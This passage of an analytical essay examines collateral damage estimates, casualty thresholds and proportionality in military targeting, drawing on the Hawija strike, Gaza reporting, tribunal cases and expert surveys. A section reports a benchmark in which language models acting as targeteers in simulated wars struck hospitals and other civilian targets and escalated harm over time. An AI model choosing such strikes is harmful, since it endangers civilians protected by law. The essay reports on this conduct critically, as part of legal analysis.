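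If the method errs on the high side, its safety margin may cover small omissions from a casualty figure. The margin does not help with a strike that analysts label low at levels 1 to 4, because those levels produce no casualty figure that could be too high. A large secondary explosion can also reach people far outside the hazard area.

A low estimate is still evidence, and for a lone vehicle in open desert it may be nearly all the evidence a commander needs. For other targets, somebody has to account for the dangers the estimate leaves out. Printing the result with a list of the excluded dangers that apply to the target would be an easy first step.

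### The legal standing of the method

All of this is consistent with the instruction, which disclaims any effect on legal obligations. Staff can follow every step and still plan an unlawful attack. Skipping a step does not by itself violate the law of armed conflict, although it may mean disobeying orders.

At the same time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff present the method as a way to support precautions in attack, and require commanders to use it in proportionality decisions. The two positions are compatible, just as a checklist helps a surgeon take reasonable care but a court would not treat a completed checklist as proof of it. Busy staff may treat the estimate as the whole legal assessment, because it produces a clear label and the rest of the assessment does not.

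The Joint Chiefs also deny that the method is state practice under customary law. American forces have made these estimates in several wars, so other governments could argue that a formal estimate has become a legal requirement. The disclaimer is meant to counter that argument by denying that the United States makes them out of legal obligation.

It probably succeeds in that, but it is less likely to stop a court from using the method as evidence of what is feasible. Feasibility depends on what a force can actually do, and a force with trained analysts, population tables and an office that models dam failures will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have looked into such things. A commander who had the time and staff for an estimate but ordered none would also have to explain why. Any breach would lie in failing to take a feasible precaution, not in departing from the instruction.

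### The Hawija strike

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s from the American-led coalition bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in Hawija, northern Iraq, and set off the explosives stored inside. US Central Command put the toll at 70 civilians killed and 400 buildings damaged, according to *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands* by the Nuhanovic Foundation, which funds and supports the survivors suing the Dutch state. Researchers from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the Iraqi group Al-Ghad and Utrecht University counted at least 85 deaths and reported damage to about 6,000 homes.

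In their collateral damage estimate, coalition staff expected the weapons to affect only one civilian structure, a shed, as The Intercept (2022) reported from US military records. Central Command's chief of targets later called the estimate "perfectly accurate" and pointed out that the method does not account for secondary explosions. Staff had followed the method and reached a low estimate, but secondary explosions killed dozens of people.

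The chief of targets also wrote that staff had spent hours reworking the target to make the estimate "executable". Such reworking can be a real precaution, since analysts normally lower an estimate by finding a smaller weapon or a better aimpoint. At Hawija, though, it could not make the estimate reflect the main danger.

Whether the strike was lawful depends first on whether that danger was foreseeable. The chief of targets did not think anyone could have predicted the size of the explosion. Sarah Holewinski Yager, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told The Intercept that planners can at least know that explosives are present and roughly how big a blast they might cause. The Intercept also cites a Dutch foreign ministry email from June 2015 that put the store at probably more than 18,000 kilograms. That email may well have been written after the strike, which would weaken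 it as evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

The Dutch officer who could veto coalition strikes knew that the damage at Hawija might exceed the estimate, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The Dutch defence ministry judged the expected knock-on effect "not excessive given the expected military advantage", as reported in DutchNews.nl's *Defence ministry was aware Hawija bombing was risky* (2020). The Dutch therefore counted some secondary effect as expected harm beyond the estimate and weighed it, which makes it difficult to argue that a secondary explosion was unforeseeable. The remaining dispute is over how large an explosion, and how many people nearby, they should have expected.

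An independent committee led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported on both points in January 2025. It concluded that the Netherlands should and could have known that the area was populated, with many displaced people living there, according to PAX's *Committee Sorgdrager*. It also found that the Dutch had inadequate information about the quantity of explosives and had taken a major risk. The Nuhanovic Foundation adds that, according to the committee, nobody ran simulations, obtained an expert analysis of secondary explosions or consulted a legal adviser before the decision to bomb. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* reports that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own and could not check what the Americans gave them. After a Dutch video of the aftermath, supposedly overwritten, turned up at a military base in 2025, the committee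 said it would modify its conclusions.

These findings point more clearly to a failure to take precautions than to a breach of the proportionality rule. The explosives were the reason for the strike, so asking what they might do to the neighbourhood was an obvious step, and the planners had time to consult an expert. Not knowing the quantity did not justify assuming it was small, and made it more important to ask. Proportionality is harder to judge, because destroying a large car bomb factory offered a considerable military advantage and would probably have saved lives elsewhere. A planner who honestly and reasonably expected a few casualties could have thought the strike lawful, but the committee's findings make it doubtful that such an expectation was reasonable.

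No court has settled the matter. Survivors sued the Dutch state in 2022, and the Nuhanovic Foundation lists the case as ongoing. According to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, the state's defence rests partly on the estimate, which it says showed only a very small risk of damage to one neighbouring building. The state also relies on an analysis of daily comings and goings around the factory. In January 2024 the District Court of The Hague ordered the state to explain further and to produce documents showing that the Dutch military could not have known the bombing would hit civilians. The state said it could not hand over most of the evidence because it was classified information belonging to the United States. Other judges were to decide whether that reason was valid.

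The court evidently does not consider a low estimate decisive, though its interim order for documents is not a ruling on the law. Metro's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the ministry still held that the strike was lawful and that the state was not liable, and that the defence minister again refused to compensate individual victims. Earlier that year, the previous minister had apologised in Iraq for what Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits "error" in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* quotes as an error based on inaccurate intelligence. But inaccurate intelligence is only part of the explanation, because the method would have excluded the explosion even with perfect information about the quantity of explosives.

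### Who is in the building

The Hawija estimate left out a kind of danger, but an estimate can also cover the right kind of harm and count the wrong people. Just Security describes a coalition strike on a building that intelligence had identified as temporary housing for Islamic State members and their families. US Central Command made its estimate seven weeks before the attack. By the time of the strike, the Islamic State members had apparently left, and two other families were moving out to escape the bombing nearby. Nobody in the building survived. The estimate may have been sound when staff made it, but the rule concerns the harm expected when the attack takes place, and in a town under bombardment a seven-week-old count is weak evidence of that harm.

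More recent data can solve that problem but create another. Journalists have reported that Israeli forces in Gaza used phone data and area averages to estimate how many people were in a building. The use of an average matters more to the legal question than the system's details do, as a simple case can illustrate.

A district might have ten identical blocks that each normally house 60 people. If phone data show that half of the 600 residents have left, the program assigns 30 people to each block. But the remaining 300 may have crowded into the four blocks that still have water, 75 in each, leaving the other six empty. The program's total for the district would then be correct, but its estimate for every block would be wrong.

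The proportionality rule applies to each attack, so an overestimate for one building can't compensate for the people killed in another, even if the errors average out across all the blocks. The errors are also unlikely to average out across the buildings a force actually strikes, because it does not choose them at random. If it is hunting a fighter who is sheltering among other people, it will tend to strike buildings that are in use. In the example, it would strike only the four crowded blocks, expecting 30 people each time and finding 75.

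Phone data can undercount people because small children have no phones, families share them, and batteries run out when the power is off. Analysts can correct for this using the number of people per phone before the war, but the war changes that number.

Using an average is not unlawful in itself. The American population tables also apply one figure to many buildings, and phone data at least reflect where people are this week. If a force cannot learn more before it must act, the average may be the best information reasonably available, in which case the commander may base the expectation of harm on it. But a commander who knows that the figure is an average also knows that some buildings hold far more people, and in a district full of displaced families can easily foresee that the error will be an undercount. If a drone could watch the entrance for a few hours before the strike, and nothing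 urgent prevents it, the duty to do everything feasible to verify the expected harm requires that observation.

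## Whether a number can show that harm is excessive

Suppose the staff planning the warehouse strike count the displaced families in the flats, ask an engineer what the stored ammunition would do, and arrive at a sound estimate of ten deaths. They still do not know whether the attack is lawful, because someone must compare those deaths with what the attack would achieve to judge whether they are excessive.

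### What "excessive" compares

Judging whether harm is excessive means weighing deaths, injuries and ruined homes against military gains such as a delayed offensive or a weakened air defence. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* describes this as a comparison "between unlike quantities and values", quoting a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal. It also quotes the Israeli military's 2006 manual, which states that there is no set formula for making the comparison.

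Writing the comparison as a formula makes the difficulty plain. Harm would be excessive if

H > k × A

where H is the expected number of deaths, A is a score for the military advantage, and k is the number of deaths that one point of advantage can justify. Staff can estimate H. They could also give A a score, although two officers might score the same bridge quite differently. But nobody knows k. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist who has tested how experts apply the rule, told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that the researchers had hoped experts would help them find this coefficient, "but they couldn't".

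One way around the problem is to measure both civilian harm and military advantage in lives, as the Israeli jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests in a reply printed with Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*. This works fairly well for a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town. For a bridge, planners would have to guess how its loss would change the campaign and how many lives that change would save. Even then, someone has to set k by deciding how many enemy civilians may die to save one soldier.

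People can compare things without a common unit, at least when the difference is large. Killing 300 civilians to destroy one lorry, for example, is clearly excessive. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC accepted that some cases are clear and others doubtful, and said that the interests of civilians should prevail in the doubtful ones.

Lawyers also disagree about how large the imbalance has to be. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, a paper from the American security think tank JINSA, interprets "excessive" as a marked imbalance, so harm slightly greater than the advantage would not make an attack unlawful. Kremnitzer would allow an attack only if the advantage significantly outweighed the harm, but proposes this as a stricter rule than the present one. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander in an international conflict is guilty of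 a war crime for launching a disproportionate attack only if the harm is "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage, so an attack can break the proportionality rule without being a crime under that statute.

### The estimate, the threshold and the limit that does not exist

Public arguments about "acceptable" casualties often confuse three numbers. The collateral damage estimate is a forecast, which can turn out to be wrong. The casualty threshold is an instruction about who decides, so it can be wise or unwise but not true or false. A legal limit would be the maximum number of civilian deaths allowed for a given kind of target, but the law of armed conflict sets no such number.

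Falling below the threshold therefore doesn't make a strike lawful, and a strike referred to a more senior officer may still be lawful. Likewise, a threshold of zero doesn't mean the law prohibits every attack that will kill a civilian. David Deptula, a retired American general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, complained to Defense Daily that the zero threshold in the war against Islamic State went far beyond what international law required.

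### Thirty years of American practice, most of it classified

In the 1990s American commanders worked without a fixed number. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who later helped run the air war against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that proportionality was then largely a judgement call for the commander, sometimes for a single pilot. Deptula recalled one such call from the patrols over northern Iraq, when Iraqi forces parked missile launchers beside mosques and Deptula had aircraft drop 500-pound bombs filled with concrete instead of explosive.

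Gersten traces the change to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into a car with four people nearby. Gersten's team believed the four were bodyguards, but a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida replied that nobody could prove it. General Charles Wald, who commanded the air forces, had to hold fire, and Omar escaped.

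Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on thresholds in advance. According to Gersten, a commander with a threshold of six who saw four possible civilians could tell the lawyers to stand down. The threshold was therefore used from the start to permit strikes as well as to limit them.

The reported values vary widely. The threshold was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), citing the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, gives a reported figure of 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Against Islamic State, the threshold depended on the target and was typically zero for a low-level commander. For Osama bin Laden, it had been 30. For much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the Pentagon relaxed the rules at the end of 2016.

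Gersten sometimes needed a threshold of 14 or 15 at short notice and would wake General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for it. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Gersten took this as trust in the commander's own legal judgement. If the recollection is accurate, though, having to ask Austin added little independent review.

The Pentagon dropped casualty thresholds from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful". Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who advises PAX, said a threshold is no better than the estimate it is applied to. A strike with an estimate of 15 passes a threshold of 20 even if 45 people are in the building. Garlasco's team relied on old census figures when choosing targets in Iraq in 2003.

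Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, regretted the removal. Woods argued that thresholds make distant commanders think about people on the ground, and saw strong evidence that civilians fare better when the number is low. That may well be right, but leaders who set a low threshold usually want few casualties and press for restraint in other ways too, so it's hard to attribute the better outcomes to the number alone.

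It is not publicly known whether thresholds have since returned. When Defense Daily reported on the issue during the Biden administration, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon would reinstate them. Limits for a particular operation normally appear in rules of engagement, which are often classified. Removing thresholds from general doctrine would probably not stop a commander from setting one for a single campaign.

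### A referral or a permission

The best-known defence of thresholds comes from Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army lawyer, and Wald, the general who had to let Omar go. *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, their article in The Cipher Brief, describes the threshold as a precaution that determines who decides on a strike but not whether the strike is lawful. As the risk to civilians rises, the decision passes to commanders with more experience, better resources and a wider view of the war. Below the threshold, the local commander must still assess proportionality.

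Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that a threshold fixes in advance how many civilian deaths will be tolerated, and that commanders then treat harm within that limit as normal. Dorsey also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. A commander told to expect eight deaths may keep basing judgments on a figure near eight even after new information has made it doubtful.

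In Dorsey's view, decision aids extend an older habit of turning legal judgements into statistics. They produce more figures more quickly and present them as optimised results, which discourages people from questioning them and can add to automation bias.

Corn and Wald are right about the legal function of a threshold, but Dorsey's argument is compatible with theirs. An officer can know that a low estimate is not a legal finding and still examine a strike marked "low" less carefully. Gersten's account supports Dorsey, since the number was partly meant to end arguments with lawyers. But anchoring can also favour civilians. A threshold of zero means someone has to justify even a single expected death, so the objection is strongest against high thresholds.

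The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior Hamas fighter in Gaza and, on several occasions, more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. Dorsey quotes a source from that report who said that strikes with 20 civilian deaths needed no special permission and that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. Corn and Wald wrote their defence in response to that article, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

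In response to the April report, the Israeli military said that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected advantage and harm for every target, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its methods complied with the law.

An order that lets officers approve up to 20 civilian deaths is lawful if they weigh the expected harm against the military advantage of each strike. A routine allowance of that size for the least important fighters is hard to reconcile with that requirement, because many of those targets would offer only a small advantage. Anonymous soldiers can describe a general practice, but they cannot show what each officer considered, and outsiders lack the strike records that might show it.

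### Two strikes, ten expected deaths

Suppose an army can bomb a shed holding a few crates of rifle ammunition, which the enemy could replace within a day, or a command post from which the enemy is directing an attack on a surrounded brigade. Planners expect either strike to kill ten civilians, even after doing what they can to reduce the harm. With a threshold of 20, both strikes are rated "low". A reasonable commander would have to refuse the strike on the shed but could well approve the one on the command post.

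Any single threshold the army sets will put some unlawful strikes below the line and some lawful ones above it. The shed strike would probably still be excessive if it were expected to kill three people. The command post strike would be "high" if it were expected to kill 30, but it might still be lawful.

A separate threshold for each type of target, as the Americans had for low-level commanders and for bin Laden, is better than a single one, but a target's type is a poor guide to its value. Killing a junior commander who is about to lead an assault brings a greater military advantage than killing one of the same rank who is at home with a broken leg. *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, adds that the advantage depends heavily on the level of warfare that an attack affects. A bridge that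 is only a convenience for one battalion in March can be an army's only supply route in April.

Expected military advantage and expected civilian harm can also change independently. Suppose the planners learn that there is only an even chance that the enemy staff are in the command post tonight. On a crude calculation, this halves the expected advantage. The families next door are at home either way, so the estimate of harm is still ten, and the strike that seemed justified an hour ago may no longer be.

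### The 200-metre yardstick in Gotovina

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia once relied on a fixed number to judge an attack. The case concerned Croatian artillery fire on Knin and three other Serb-held towns in August 1995. The main issue was distinction, so the judges had to infer whether the gunners under General Ante Gotovina had aimed at military targets in the towns or at the towns themselves.

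In April 2011 the trial judges treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a known military target as consistent with fire at that target, and shells that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. Largely on this basis, they found that the Croatian forces had attacked the towns indiscriminately and convicted Gotovina and a second commander, Mladen Markač.

The appeal judges rejected the 200-metre standard in November 2012. All five agreed that the trial judges had not explained where it came from and that the evidence did not support it. How far shells scatter depends on factors such as the gun, the range and the weather. The trial judges had no detailed evidence on these factors and had used the same distance for all four towns. The appeal judges overturned the convictions by three votes to two. The dissenting judges thought other evidence, including Gotovina's order to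 shell the towns, could still prove the case.

The ruling does not prevent courts from using numbers. The figure was flawed because it had no basis, and a court with firing tables and the positions of the guns could have worked out a defensible margin of error. The radii in the American estimation method are based on weapons tests, but no test could show that 20 is the right number of civilians to kill for a junior fighter.

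The trial judges had also found one attack disproportionate, the shelling of an apartment used by the Serb leader Milan Martić. They accepted that Martić was a lawful target but considered the chance of hitting him slight and the danger to the neighbours considerable. The appeal majority faulted this finding too, because the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made findings on the resulting casualties and damage. A court that finds harm excessive therefore has to set out both the harm and the military advantage.

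### What numbers are good for

Real commanders are often tired and rushed, and they differ from one another, but critics often compare thresholds with an ideal commander who weighs every case carefully. If two commanders consider identical strikes in neighbouring sectors and only one approves, residents' lives depend on which side of the boundary they live on. A common threshold at least sends both cases to the same superior.

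Some of this variation is built into the law. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, points out that reasonable commanders often give different weight to the same considerations, and that the rule clearly puts flexibility ahead of consistency. That description is fair, but it is a weak answer to someone who asks why the army spared one house and destroyed a similar one.

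Numerical estimates also leave a record that investigators can use later. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy 2019) notes, in introducing an experiment on how people judge strikes afterwards, that an investigator may consider only the information available when the commander decided. That information is difficult to reconstruct from memory once the casualties are known. A written estimate made before the strike protects a commander who reasonably expected two deaths and exposes one who expected fifty. Records from many strikes can also reveal patterns that no single file would show. If a unit has a threshold of 20 and its estimates are repeatedly 18 or 19, a reviewer should ask how staff arrived at them.

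Sarah Holewinski Yager, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended thresholds to Defense Daily as a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about civilian casualties that might otherwise not take place. This seems the strongest argument for thresholds, though it supports using a number only to start that conversation, not to decide whether the harm is excessive.

A force can get some of the benefits of a threshold without setting one. Wright (2012) proposed a seven-step targeting method, with a standard for excessive harm that combines subjective and objective elements. A form that makes the commander write down the expected harm, the expected advantage and the reason for preferring one over the other would give a reviewer more information than a threshold does. But it would take longer to fill in, which matters in dynamic targeting.

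### How far experts disagree

The best evidence on how people apply the rule comes from an experiment by Daniel Statman, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, and four co-authors (*Unreliable Protection*, *European Journal of International Law*, 2020). They recruited 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public.

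Each participant read about two possible attacks in a war, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The text made clear that no less harmful way of gaining the same advantage existed, so that views about precautions would not affect the answers. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then chose whether the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, with almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number of deaths that they had to name. They could also decline to answer.

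The officers and academics in Statman and colleagues' study mostly avoided the two extreme answers, which suggests that they understood the rule, but the numbers they named were far apart.

| Group | Headquarters: median maximum deaths | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median maximum deaths | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
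| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

If staff expected 100 deaths from an attack on the headquarters, at least half of the officers who named a number would have had to call the attack unlawful, and at least a quarter would have accepted twice as many deaths. These ranges leave out the most extreme half of the answers. Nationality explained part of the spread. American officers and academics named higher numbers than the others and disagreed more among themselves. Even within a single nationality, no expert group reached the minimum level of agreement the researchers had set.

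The researchers also tested whether the answers depended on relevant considerations. Individual officers and academics accepted, on average, more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, but the public did not do so reliably. Some participants first had to say whether an attack that would kill 30 civilians was permissible. That figure should not affect anyone's view of the maximum acceptable number of deaths, but it shifted the answers of the academics and the public. The researchers found no such effect among the officers.

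That last result is mixed evidence for Dorsey's claim about anchoring. An arbitrary number can influence people who know the law well, but the experiment did not detect an effect on the people who actually approve strikes. However, the officers were answering a questionnaire about an imaginary war, and the 30 came from a survey question. A figure from their own staff's software during a real operation might influence them more.

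The disagreement may also be less worrying than it looks. The scenarios were short, so each participant had to imagine how much the headquarters mattered, and some of the spread in their answers may come from imagining the war differently. Kremnitzer makes this point and also attributes the spread to the vagueness of the rule and to conflicting moral intuitions. Real commanders know more about the target and can argue with colleagues and a legal adviser. They also never have to name a maximum, only to approve or refuse a particular strike.

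In another reply, the Israeli legal scholar Amichai Cohen argues instead that if nobody can say which number is excessive, the protection of civilians has to come from the process of gathering intelligence, planning, giving warnings and investigating afterwards. He says that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of disproportionate attacks, the accused had also failed to take precautions, and that no conviction has rested on excess alone. In *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), three of the researchers behind the experiment doubt that experts can offer practical guidance on the number of deaths. They suggest approaching the rule through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides.

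The experiment raises problems both for those who defend human judgement and for those who want to program the rule into software. The experts' judgements varied a great deal, and their answers do not supply the value for k that the software would need. A developer who trained a model on them would have to choose between the academics' median of 125 and the officers' median of 50, and nothing in the law would justify the choice.

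### Language models as targeteers

Drinkall's benchmark, from October 2025, tested how general-purpose language models choose targets without training for the task. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, played out an air war between six fictional nations. In each simulation, one model controlled all six nations for 14 turns. Each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Each model played 30 simulations, with ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

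Four measures summarise the results. One counts the strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets such as hospitals, and another counts those on "dual-use" targets such as power stations. The other two use a simulated casualty value, which is a fixed number of deaths for each type of civilian or dual-use target. One is the average value of the strikes a model chose, and the other is based on the worst strike in each simulation.

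| Measure | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

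Every model attacked civilian targets in some simulations, and every model chose more harmful strikes as the war went on. LLaMA 3.1 also scored higher than GPT-4o on the worst-strike measure. The number of civilian targets struck differed statistically significantly only between LLaMA 3.1 and Gemini 2.5, and the models did not differ significantly on dual-use targets. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. Drinkall concludes that a force choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

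The set-up may have made the models look more aggressive than they are. Half of the 30 actions were strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this could have encouraged attacks. The study also had no human comparison group, so it's unclear how officers would have played the same game.

The counts of civilian strikes are more useful for legal assessment than the casualty values, because bombing a hospital that has no military use is unlawful whatever the number of deaths. Drinkall set each casualty value by averaging three past events, so a strike on a bridge always counts as 5 deaths and one on a railway station as 30, regardless of location or time of day. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, and the benchmark does not score military advantage. It therefore measures how much estimated harm a model's choices involve, but cannot show whether any of that harm was excessive.

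All three models are now old, and OpenAI and Google have replaced theirs with much stronger systems, so Drinkall's rates should not be read as describing what is available in late 2026. Newer models follow complicated instructions better and would probably choose fewer hospitals if given the rules, but a force would have to repeat the test on the model it means to use, with its own instructions and data. The clear goal for strikes on civilian targets is zero, but there is no such goal for expected deaths. A model that tolerated 20 deaths per strike would not be more lawful than one that tolerated 30 unless its targets were worth as much, and judging that requires the comparison on which the experts could not agree.

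## When a commander may rely on a machine's output

To weigh harm against advantage, a commander must first hold some beliefs about the facts, such as that the warehouse holds ammunition or that sixty people live next door. Almost all of this information comes from someone or something else. Lawyers use the reasonable commander test to judge whether the commander was entitled to believe it.

### The reasonable commander

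The phrase "reasonable commander" does not appear in Additional Protocol I. Lawyers usually trace the test to the trial of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. In December 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" who stood in the attacker's position and made reasonable use of the information to hand could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. The judges applied a similar test to distinction, under which nobody may attack a person whom they could not reasonably believe, on the information they have, to be a combatant.

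Under the Galić test, a commander's sincerity is not enough. An officer who never looked at the available information is not well informed, and one who received a warning but didn't read it has not made reasonable use of it. But the judges also put the hypothetical well-informed person in the attacker's actual position, which allows for rank and time pressure.

In a 2018 article on the standard, Ian Henderson and Kate Reece call it objective but qualified. It is objective because the commander's own belief does not settle the matter. It is qualified because the commander is compared with someone who has military training and experience, not with an ordinary member of the public. A trained officer in 2026 can therefore be expected to know that target-finding programs make mistakes.

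The American standard starts from good faith. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual provides "authoritative legal guidance" for its personnel (*Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Just Security). The July 2023 revision requires decision-makers to have "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, Voss (2023) acknowledges that this phrase sounds wholly subjective, but reads the Manual as demanding both good faith and reasonableness, because the next lines require professional judgement and make what is reasonable depend on the circumstances. Geoffrey Corn, a former army lawyer, has pointed out that others could read the standard as purely subjective. On that reading, an officer who sincerely trusted a useless program would comply with the Manual but fail the test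 in Galić.

The 2023 revision also reversed what Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) calls a longstanding American position. The 2016 edition stated that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. Under the new text, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Voss doubts that this changes how much evidence an attacker needs, since the old edition already ruled out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". The revision still raises the question of whether a match on a decision aid's screen counts as information that defeats the presumption. A match from an untested program seems closer to speculation.

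### How much doubt the law allows

In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue that attackers may sometimes go ahead despite some doubt. They point out that states have never followed the Protocol's rules on doubt literally, which would forbid almost every attack because some doubt nearly always remains. They decline to set a percentage for how much doubt is too much. In their view that depends on the whole situation, and they leave the answer in each case to the reasonable commander. They write their approach as formulas only to show how the variables affect one another, and they warn that using the formulas to calculate decisions would badly distort their intent.

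The 2023 Manual lists factors that affect how certain a commander must be, including the time and resources reasonably available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage.

A program may report an 80 percent probability that a van carries a rocket launcher. If the van is on an empty road and seems about to fire on a town, a commander could reasonably attack. If it is parked outside a block of flats for the night and a drone is available to watch it, the commander has to wait and keep watching. The probability is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself determine whether an attack is lawful.

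### Second-hand information

The law does not distinguish between information from people and information from machines. If an informant reports ammunition in a warehouse, a reasonable commander wants to know how the informant found out, how often the informant's earlier tips were right, when the informant was last there and whether anyone else can confirm the report. The same questions apply when a program marks the warehouse on a map.

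A program with a faulty rule will be wrong about every similar building, whereas an informant who is wrong about one warehouse may be right about the next. Several outputs can also seem to confirm each other when they rely on the same data. If the map, the target ranking and the damage estimate all take the building's identity from the same database, the commander has only one source for it.

The danger of relying on faulty targeting data predates AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply office. The CIA director later told Congress that none of the databases used to validate targets held the embassy's correct location. The committee that reviewed the air campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them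 wrong information.

That conclusion protects individuals who rely on a normal channel, but it doesn't show that the state did everything feasible to verify the target. The same committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets.

### Conditions for reasonable reliance

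No treaty sets out when a commander may rely on software. But the attacker's belief must be reasonable, and planners must do everything feasible to verify the target. Four conditions follow fairly directly from these requirements.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats as the first precaution measuring the false positive rate, meaning how often the tool wrongly classes civilians or civilian objects as targets. Without that rate, nobody can judge whether the method distinguishes well enough to be lawful, or how much a further check would help. Wolf adds that using the tool may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the rate is extremely high and human operators do not correct the errors. Commanders need not run the tests themselves, but they should know that someone has and roughly what the result was.

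**Current data.** The Manual's examples of feasible precautions include reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals and when new information or changed circumstances warrant it. The treaty definition of a military objective also supports using current data, because it refers to the circumstances "ruling at the time".

**Tested conditions.** Wolf describes a program trained on data in which most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The program may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. If a force then uses it where the civilians belong to the first group, it will wrongly flag many of them as fighters. The original test result was accurate, but it is little evidence of how the program will perform in the new place.

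Wolf recommends that the human operator cross-check the output, where feasible, using a feature that the program has not already used. The Manual mentions visual identification by surveillance aircraft. How far this duty goes depends on the meaning of "feasible". Wolf interprets it to mean that attackers must take a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. This test is easier to apply than the usual test of what is practically possible, but also easier to abuse, since a force that puts a very high value on speed can claim that the delay from almost any check outweighs the benefit to civilians.

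A tool that fails one of these tests can still be useful. An untested program may supply a tip, as an anonymous letter can, provided staff then verify the target by other means.

The same reasoning applies to a commander who overrides a tool. The tool's output is part of the information available to the commander, though it isn't binding. A commander who approves a strike despite the tool's warning should be able to explain why the warning was wrong or outweighed.

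### Small error rates, many wrong targets

An error rate that sounds small can still be disastrous when a program searches a large population for a few fighters. For example, a program might search a city with a million adults and correctly flag 90 percent of the fighters.

| Fighters among 1,000,000 adults | Share of civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of everyone flagged |
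|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 69% |

In the first row, the program clears 99 percent of civilians, yet more than a third of the people on its list are civilians because the city has 49 civilians for every fighter. In the third row, the program is equally accurate, but the city has fewer fighters, so most of the people on the list are civilians. A force that tested the program in the first city and used it in the second would be relying on a figure that no longer applied.

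The phrase "false positive rate" can refer to either percentage. A software developer may mean the share of civilians wrongly flagged, while Wolf's examples concern the share of flagged people who are civilians. A commander who hears "1 percent" needs to ask which group it is a percentage of, because in the first row the two figures are 1 percent and 35 percent.

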